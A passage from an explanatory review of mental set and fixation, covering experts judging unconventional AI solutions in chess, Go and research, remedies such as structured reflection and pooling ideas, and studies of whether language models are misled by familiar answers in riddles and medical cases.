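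In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored results instead of agreement with experts. They had 24 human experts and 20 AI models plan experiments for eight tasks in AI research. A separate AI system did all the programming, so the scores depended on choosing good experiments and interpreting them well. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a given score with less than half the computing time of the best human attempt. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the best model matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time. The tasks were different, so this does not prove that the researchers were wrong. But a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks in a test of agreement whenever it disagreed with them.

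*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) contains nearly half of the design needed to test the claim. Five researchers read summaries of 150 AI proposals, all put into a uniform style, and rated how non-obvious each proposal was. The proposals ranged from obvious to surprising, and all had already beaten the best comparison method on their tasks. If the study had also included a similar number of failed proposals, another group of experts could have predicted which proposals would succeed.

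The ratings would not suit that test, though, because the five researchers scored how easily someone could have inferred that a proposal would work. Experts would therefore do worse on the non-obvious proposals by definition. Counting how often people had used each approach would avoid this problem.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that did not appear in human play, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

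The grandmasters first chose moves in puzzles based on these ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines of its calculation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
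| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages imply 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. Top experts can apparently learn unconventional ideas from a machine quickly. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and no other grandmasters practised on ordinary puzzles for comparison.

The grandmasters' comments are more direct evidence of how they judged the moves. In the last stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, as the opening specialists had done with the right plan. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn at the edge of the board while behind in material. A grandmaster considered this move and rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero keeps advancing the pawn because it evaluates the rook as badly placed.

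Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have fallen back on strategies they knew better, even when they had learned the new idea. They offer this as speculation and do not say how often it happened. AlphaZero's choice is not proven to be the best move, so some of the grandmasters' preferred moves may have been nearly as good.

When the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's calculations, they praised many of the ideas, including some they called unnatural. This suggests that they could appreciate an unconventional solution once they saw where it led. However, they knew that the moves came from a program stronger than themselves, and the researchers had not mixed in any bad moves, so indiscriminate admiration could also explain their comments.

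### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. One of its moves, the 37th of a game, completely surprised Lee and the commentators. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied how professionals changed their play afterwards. They assessed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with the move that a later program, KataGo, rated best.

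The quality of professional Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it was only about 0.09 points worse.

Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this improvement. Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved, as did moves later in the opening, where almost every position is new, and replies to opponents who had departed from the program's recommendations.

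A whole profession therefore changed its habits within a few years, which is evidence against strong, permanent resistance to unconventional machine solutions. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the programs had proved their strength by winning, and professionals could study them at leisure and try out the ideas in their own games. A doctor or engineer judging a single odd recommendation has much less evidence and less opportunity to test it.

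The long flat period before 2016 could reflect a mental set shared by the whole profession, or the players may not have known the better moves. Nobody gave them a matched test like the one the chess masters took. KataGo may also favour a style that players have copied from similar programs, so some of the measured improvement may reflect a change of style.

### Unusual advice or any advice?

An expert who ignores unusual advice from a machine may ignore its ordinary advice too. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that experienced players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, followed 6.4% of the moves an AI system suggested, while novices followed 32.6%. Experienced players followed 3.4% of its suggested messages to other players, and novices followed 6.3%.

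These rates cover both usual and unusual advice, so experienced players seem to have been reluctant to take advice in general. They may also have needed it less. Following the suggested moves was correlated with slightly better results across all players, but this does not show that experienced players did worse because they ignored the program.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes a wider pattern in which experts underuse good advice and novices follow bad advice too readily. It cites work by Jussupow and others, who found that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

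This looks more like mental set, with the radiologist's own diagnosis as the familiar solution. But advice that contradicts a radiologist can still be conventional. The program may have named a common disease when the radiologist had thought of a rare one.

Ignoring contrary advice can also be reasonable. Suppose that a radiologist and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so the radiologist has no reason to give way. If the program is right 95% of the time, it will be right in 68% of their disagreements:

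(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68%

The radiologist should now usually defer to the program, but doing so will be a mistake in about a third of these cases. To show that experts resist the program's advice too much, researchers have to compare how often experts override the program with how often it is wrong when they disagree with it. To show that experts resist unconventional advice in particular, researchers would have to make this comparison separately for conventional and unconventional advice.

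*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) notes that people both reject accurate AI advice and accept wrong advice, depending partly on how confident they are in their own judgement, and that this confidence may be misplaced. A tendency to reject machine solutions could explain only the first mistake.

### Other reasons to reject a good solution

Even if experts did reject good unconventional solutions from machines, mental set would be only one possible reason. Each reason suggests a different change that should make experts more willing to accept such solutions.

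| Reason for rejection | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| Mental set | Making the familiar solution plainly unworkable |
| Distrust of machines | Hiding the source |
| Missing explanation | Showing the reasoning behind the solution |
| Professional stake | Choosing equally skilled judges who have nothing to lose |
| Reasonable caution | Giving evidence that such solutions usually work, and that people can carry them out |

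Distrust is hard to rule out because experts can often guess the source. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI work, but they also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work. Baig and colleagues hid the source more successfully when they entered two AI proposals in a real selection of research projects without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed, yet one proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Distrust of machines cannot explain those rankings, but two proposals are too few to show much about how the selectors judged AI ideas.

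Missing explanations are a particular problem with game programs. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that a chess engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest but not the idea behind the move. A move's value depends on what it makes possible or prevents later, so a player may reject a good move without seeing its purpose. The player's mistake would then come from a lack of information, not a mental set. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's calculations had some of this information, which may be why they could appreciate moves they had not chosen.

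Explanations can also make judgement worse. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and others in which an AI system recommended which innovation proposals should pass a screening. When the system added written reasons, evaluators followed its recommendations more often, especially recommendations to reject. They were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they paid less attention to the proposals. Only recommendations without reasons led to better decisions than evaluators made alone. An experiment on missing explanations would therefore need to include wrong solutions with persuasive explanations as well as correct solutions.

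Professional stake is the least studied of these reasons in the work described here. A mathematician may not want a machine to solve a problem they have spent months on, while someone who works for an AI company may want it to succeed. Abouzaid and colleagues guarded against the second stake by barring the mathematicians who supplied problems from working or consulting for AI companies during the project. Kang and Kim found that criticism made experts more certain, which suggests that a threatened expert might be harder to persuade, but their experiments did not involve machine solutions.

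Caution may be justified even when a machine's solution is the best one available, because the solution can depend on follow-up steps that the machine would perform well and the person would not. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), chess players received a limited number of recommended moves. Recommendations that took account of how people play led to better results than the objectively best moves, particularly among players of low and medium skill. The best moves could lead to positions that these players handled badly. This advantage shrank as recommendations became more frequent, because players also got help in the difficult positions.

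A club player who plays a simpler move than the engine's top-ranked one may be making the better choice, but a researcher who measured only agreement with the engine would count it as an error.

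## Trials of ways to reduce fixation

The candidate masters who overlooked the three-move checkmate were looking for it, with unlimited time and clear instructions, so people who miss a better solution do not necessarily need to try harder. Researchers have therefore tried other remedies, such as interrupting people, changing how a task looks, or having several people work on it separately. Most participants were students, junior doctors or programmers with a few years' experience, so it is uncertain whether these remedies would help a grandmaster or a senior surgeon.

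### Warnings and wording

Luchins tried the simplest remedy, warning his volunteers, "Don't be blind." A general warning could help with the water jars, because the short method is easy to see once a person checks for it. It is less useful to a candidate master who is already searching for a better move but keeps looking at the wrong squares.

A more specific warning tells people which ideas to avoid. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (Oppenheimer and Patterson, 2025) cites a 1993 study by Smith and colleagues in which people had to produce creative ideas after seeing examples. Telling them not to conform to the examples did not make them conform less. In Wiley's baseball experiments, a warning not to use baseball knowledge also failed. Because people in both studies had been told what to avoid, they probably weren't using those ideas just to please the researchers.

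The wording of the task can make a difference. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) asked 42 postgraduate students with at least a year of software experience to design a health and fitness app in an hour. Everyone got the same list of 25 features, presented to one group as "ideas" (the system "might" measure calorie intake, for example) and to the other as "requirements" (the system "shall" measure it). Two judges scored the anonymous designs in random order.

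The group with "ideas" produced more original designs, and the group with "requirements" produced more practical ones. If we pick one design at random from each group, the "ideas" design is 49 percentage points more likely to be the more original of the two than the less original. The "requirements" design has a 41-point advantage in practicality. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true difference in originality could be as small as 13 points. The researchers found a similar trade-off in a second experiment with 34 students, when they sorted the requirements by priority.

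The students given "requirements" may not have been fixated at all. Someone who reads that a system "shall" do something has good reason to include it, even if the result is less original. The experiments are still useful to managers who want new ideas, because a brief that presents every wish as a requirement may discourage such ideas. But these managers would have to accept somewhat less practical ideas.

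### Breaks and forgetting

Incubation means putting a problem aside for a while. Sio and Ormerod reviewed experiments on it in 2009, and Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, write that people usually do better on their second attempt. A break may help because the misleading idea fades, or because people return to the problem in a different frame of mind. This finding may not apply to experts, since the break in Wiley's baseball experiment helped only people who knew little about baseball.

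Gauselmann and Tempel tried to weaken misleading ideas before people started on a problem. They showed 72 people recruited online a series of German words, some of them misleading for the puzzles that followed, and told them after each word whether to remember or forget it. In one puzzle, participants had to find a word that forms a compound with each of the German words for "hut", "food" and "tax". The answer is "dog", but they had just seen "mountain", "bowl" and "money", each of which goes with only one of the three.

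| Instruction for the misleading words | Solved puzzles with misleading words | Solved other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| Forget | 36.7% | 37.6% |

The misleading words lowered the scores of people who had to remember them but had no significant effect on people who had to forget them. The difference between the groups on the affected puzzles was moderate (d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation). But the forgetting group did not solve significantly more puzzles overall (about 37%, compared with 35% for the other group), because it did slightly worse on the unaffected puzzles.

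In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, fixation was reduced even though participants were not told to forget the misleading words. They practised recalling only the neutral words on a list, which made the misleading words harder to recall.

Both methods worked on words that people had learned minutes before. A chess player who has known the smothered mate for years cannot forget it when asked, and forgetting it would be undesirable because it is usually the right idea.

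### A new colour scheme for programmers

Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, tested a forgetting instruction on habits that people had formed at work. Many routine tasks in Python have both a roundabout solution and a recommended one. For instance, a programmer can add up a list of numbers with a loop or with the built-in function "sum". The researchers screened 129 Python developers to find people who used the roundabout solution even though they had ticked the recommended function as one they knew. They found 57, of whom 39 completed the experiment.

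These developers solved four short tasks, then four similar ones. Before the second set, one group saw the editor's colours change from light to dark or the reverse. Another group saw the same change and also read that the first tasks had been a warm-up and that they should forget them. A control group continued without either. The idea of changing the colours came from water-jar experiments in which changing the background from a plain colour to bright photographs had reduced the effect of a mental set.

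Nobody in the two treated groups switched to the recommended solutions, while two people in the control group did. Participants rated the helpfulness of the colour change 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 5. The sample was small, but the result makes a strong benefit unlikely. If the treatments had made one person in ten switch, the chance that none of the 29 treated developers switched would have been about 5% (0.9²⁹).

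The programmers had less reason to switch than people in most experiments on mental set. The instructions asked for the most efficient code, but both solutions worked and the tasks were easy. One participant who thought of a shorter solution said it would be harder to understand when debugging. Ticking a function on a list also does not show that a person knows why it is better.

The screening results suggest that this kind of habit becomes less common with experience. Developers who showed a mental set had used Python for 25 months on average, compared with 37 months for the others. The more experienced developers may have become more flexible, or they may have learned the recommended solutions so well that using them became a habit.

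### Describing things without their uses

Tony McCaffrey's generic-parts technique is a remedy for functional fixedness. People who use it break an object into its parts and consider each part's properties separately from its usual function, according to *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025).

In the candle problem, a person would first separate "a box of tacks" into tacks and a box. The word "box" still suggests a container, so the person would next divide the box into four sides and a base. The base is a flat, stiff piece of cardboard, wide enough for a candle to stand on. The tacks are thin pieces of metal that can go through cardboard and into a wall. This description makes it much easier to see that the tacks could hold the cardboard against the wall as a shelf.

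Duncker and Adamson got a similar result by taking the tacks out of the box, which roughly doubled the success rate. The technique may let people see past an object's usual function without an experimenter changing the setup. It is probably useful only for problems in which an object's function is the main obstacle, and Munoz Rubke's results suggest that only fairly easy problems are of this kind.

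The technique is harder to apply to a familiar method. A chess player could try to list what each piece attacks and defends without naming a plan, which might draw attention to the squares needed for the three-move win. But a strong player recognises the smothered mate almost at once, before there is time to make such a list.

### Ideas from other people

A group can overcome a mental set if at least one member does not share it. Suppose that each person has a probability p of finding the better solution and that n people work independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

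1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Adding people helps little if the same idea misleads all of them. In the first chess experiment, 18% of masters found the short win, so there would be a 63% chance that at least one of five masters working separately would find it. None of the 11 candidate masters found it, so five candidate masters might have no better chance than one.

Groups usually produce more ideas if their members start by working alone. Oppenheimer and Patterson describe research showing that people who brainstorm together come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. Hearing other people's ideas narrows the range of ideas each person thinks of.

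Their experiment tested whether search engines have a similar effect. They gave 244 students three minutes to think of uses for a shield or an umbrella, with or without Google. A search for uses of an umbrella produced many suggestions, and students who could search listed 9.7 uses on average, compared with 7.8 for those who could not. A search for uses of a shield produced few suggestions, and being able to search made no significant difference.

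The researchers then combined the lists of randomly chosen students to see how many different uses a group would have. For the umbrella, small groups did better with Google, but groups of nine or more did better without it, because the students who searched tended to find the same uses. For the shield, groups of every size did better without Google. Oppenheimer and Patterson also reanalysed an earlier study of 297 people that used four other objects. In all 20 of their comparisons, large groups again had more different ideas without Google.

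These results concern the number of different ideas, and the evidence about their quality is weaker. The two people who rated the ideas in the new experiment disagreed so much that the researchers analysed their scores separately. The participants were not experts, and the task had no familiar solution that could block a better one. Still, the experiment suggests that if a team of engineers all consult the same source before a meeting, each may arrive better prepared, but the team may have fewer ideas to choose from.

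An outsider can supply an idea that experts lack, but inexperience alone is not enough. Weak chess players also missed the win that the experts missed. In Wiley and Jolly's experiment, pairs that combined high and low baseball knowledge did well on word puzzles that both partners could solve. A hospital is therefore more likely to benefit from a doctor in another specialty than from someone with no medical training.

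### Checking a diagnosis

Structured reflection gives doctors a way to question their first diagnosis. They write it down, then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. They then do the same for alternative diagnoses. In the 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, residents diagnosed misleading cases more accurately when they reflected on them this way. But they had already diagnosed those cases once, so some of the improvement could have come simply from taking a second look.

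Another approach is to teach doctors about common biases and "forcing strategies" for avoiding them. For example, a radiologist might learn to always look for a second abnormality after finding one. In a 2014 trial, Sherbino and colleagues found no benefit from this kind of training.

The two approaches may differ in that reflection directs attention to the findings in a particular case. In the kidney-stone example, a doctor who lists what the diagnosis doesn't explain might notice the fall in blood pressure. A doctor who has only learned that premature closure is common would first have to suspect that it was happening. Neither approach can replace medical knowledge.

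### Finding a solution or judging one

Incubation and pooling ideas mainly help people think of more solutions, so they are of little use to someone judging a solution that has already been presented. Pooling can even make judging harder, because somebody has to pick the best idea from a longer list. A group of chess players can check whether a proposed checkmate works, but a group of product designers may generate an excellent idea and then reject it.

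Structured reflection is the most promising remedy for judges. A reviewer could list the evidence for and against both an unfamiliar proposal and the usual approach, instead of asking only what is wrong with the new one. This might have helped the chess specialists who mentioned the right pawn advance but rejected it, because they would have had to say exactly how White could refute it in the new position. Describing a proposal without its usual labels could also help if the judge objects mainly because it uses something in an unfamiliar way.

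Pooling independent judgements, rather than ideas, would reduce errors that differ between judges, but it would not correct a mental set they all share. Forgetting the usual approach could make a judge less biased against an alternative, but the judge could then no longer compare the two.

Warning judges that experts often reject good unconventional ideas may also lead them to accept more ideas of every kind, including bad ones. Trials of remedies for judges therefore need to include wrong solutions.

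### Do language models have mental sets?

An expert can also ask a language model for a second opinion, but this will help less if the model is prone to the same mistake. Language models learn from text in which certain answers regularly follow certain questions, so they could plausibly give the usual answer even when a small detail makes it wrong.

Early tests found large effects. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used 494 puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect, where contestants sort 16 clues into four groups. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Churchill belongs with animals from adverts and Castro with gay districts. GPT-4 solved at most seven of the puzzles, while the contestants solved 285. When the researchers swapped groups between puzzles to reduce the false leads,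 GPT-4 solved up to 68. The swaps may also have made the groups easier to tell apart, so reduced fixation may not explain the whole improvement.

That result is now out of date. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that models scored well on Connections, a New York Times game with the same format, although they might have seen some of the puzzles in training. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 87.5%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. But these puzzles test word association, not resistance to a misleading answer.

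The results of one medical test are also out of date. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that combine a familiar cue with a detail that rules out the usual answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but who was born without a brain. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, got 52% of the questions right, and five physicians averaged 66%.

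Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tested newer models on 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. One description in each pair is a typical case of a disease. The other has key findings that indicate a different disease, but most of its other details are the same. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

| Model | Typical case right | Both cases right | Kept the first diagnosis in the altered case (when right on the typical one) |
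|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with an evidence check | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more susceptible to the Einstellung effect. When either model diagnosed the typical case correctly, it also got the altered one right about 29% of the time (15.8 ÷ 54.3 and 12.4 ÷ 42.1). GPT-5 repeated the first diagnosis more often, while Claude more often gave some other wrong answer.

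The test also lacks an important check from the chess experiments, where players who missed the short win later showed that they could find it. In *MedEinst*, success on the typical case shows only that a model can recognise the first disease. The model may be unable to recognise the second in any patient. GPT-5 got just over half of the typical cases right, so we would expect it to fail many of the altered cases even if they contained nothing misleading. The fall from 54% to 29% is a better rough guide to the harm than the 52% in the last column.

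The evidence check in the last row resembles structured reflection. The system lists possible diseases, looks for findings that distinguish them and identifies which findings each disease should produce. It also learns from practice cases. The whole system doubled the share of pairs that Qwen3-32B got right, mainly by improving its performance on typical cases. Among pairs where the model got the typical case right, its success on the altered case rose only from 29% to 35%. Two systems in which several copies of Qwen3-32B discussed each case did worse on typical cases than a single copy.

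Riddles provide clearer evidence that a remembered answer can mislead a model. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones.

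The researchers also checked how well the models could complete each riddle from its opening words. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this from a mental set. The results do not show that people are more flexible than models. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no familiar answer to mislead them.

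The models in this experiment answered without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91% across both kinds of riddle. Evidence from physics problems is mixed. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports how models perform when a familiar formula no longer applies. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and one other model lost 12 to 32 percentage points on one set of these problems, but the two GPT models had no detectable loss on another set. Reasoning reduced the loss for the larger Gemma 4 model from 28 points to 13, but increased it for some small models.

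A model may fail on an unusual problem because it lacks relevant knowledge, not only because of mental set. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found that GPT-5 played well in common opening positions and badly when the pieces stood on random squares. With little reasoning, it proposed illegal moves in most of the random positions. Those positions had no familiar plan to fixate on, so it more likely failed because it had little relevant knowledge. Leela Chess Zero, a program built for chess, made no illegal moves in any position. A chess player who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking a chess engine than a language model.

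None of these tests included GPT-6 or later models, so the size of the effect in the best current models is uncertain.

### How to ask for a second opinion

A user's suggestion can also mislead a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave ten models problems along with a wrong answer, presented as either the user's suggestion or the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38% worse on mathematics and 40% worse on programming as a result. Repeating the mistake over several turns generally made performance worse. When given a correct example, the models tended to reuse its approach even when others would have worked.

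This resembles diagnostic momentum among doctors. An expert who wants an independent opinion from the model should therefore start a new conversation and describe the problem without suggesting an answer. An expert who wants the model to judge a particular solution has to show it that solution, but could first ask it to solve the problem in a separate conversation. The expert could then compare the proposed solution with an alternative that it had not influenced.

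Telling a model to avoid a mistake may work no better than telling a person to. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command after being shown that it failed. An instruction not to repeat failed commands made no significant difference while the failed command stayed in the conversation. Replacing the exact command with a description of what had gone wrong made repetition about half a million times less likely, and the models stopped repeating it.

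People's own habits can limit what they get from a model too. Liu and colleagues had 450 people use ChatGPT for tasks such as planning a diet, and found that those who had used search engines a lot wrote structured queries and rarely changed them. Participants wrote more detailed and varied requests when the answers did not meet their expectations, just as people in the chess experiments were more likely to change their approach when they could see that it was not working.

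A language model's independent answer may repeat a whole profession's mental set, because the model learned largely from that profession's writing. AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, without studying human games, which may be why it found ideas that grandmasters had not considered. Medicine has no equivalent of this self-play, so a model may agree with a doctor simply because it learned from the same textbooks.
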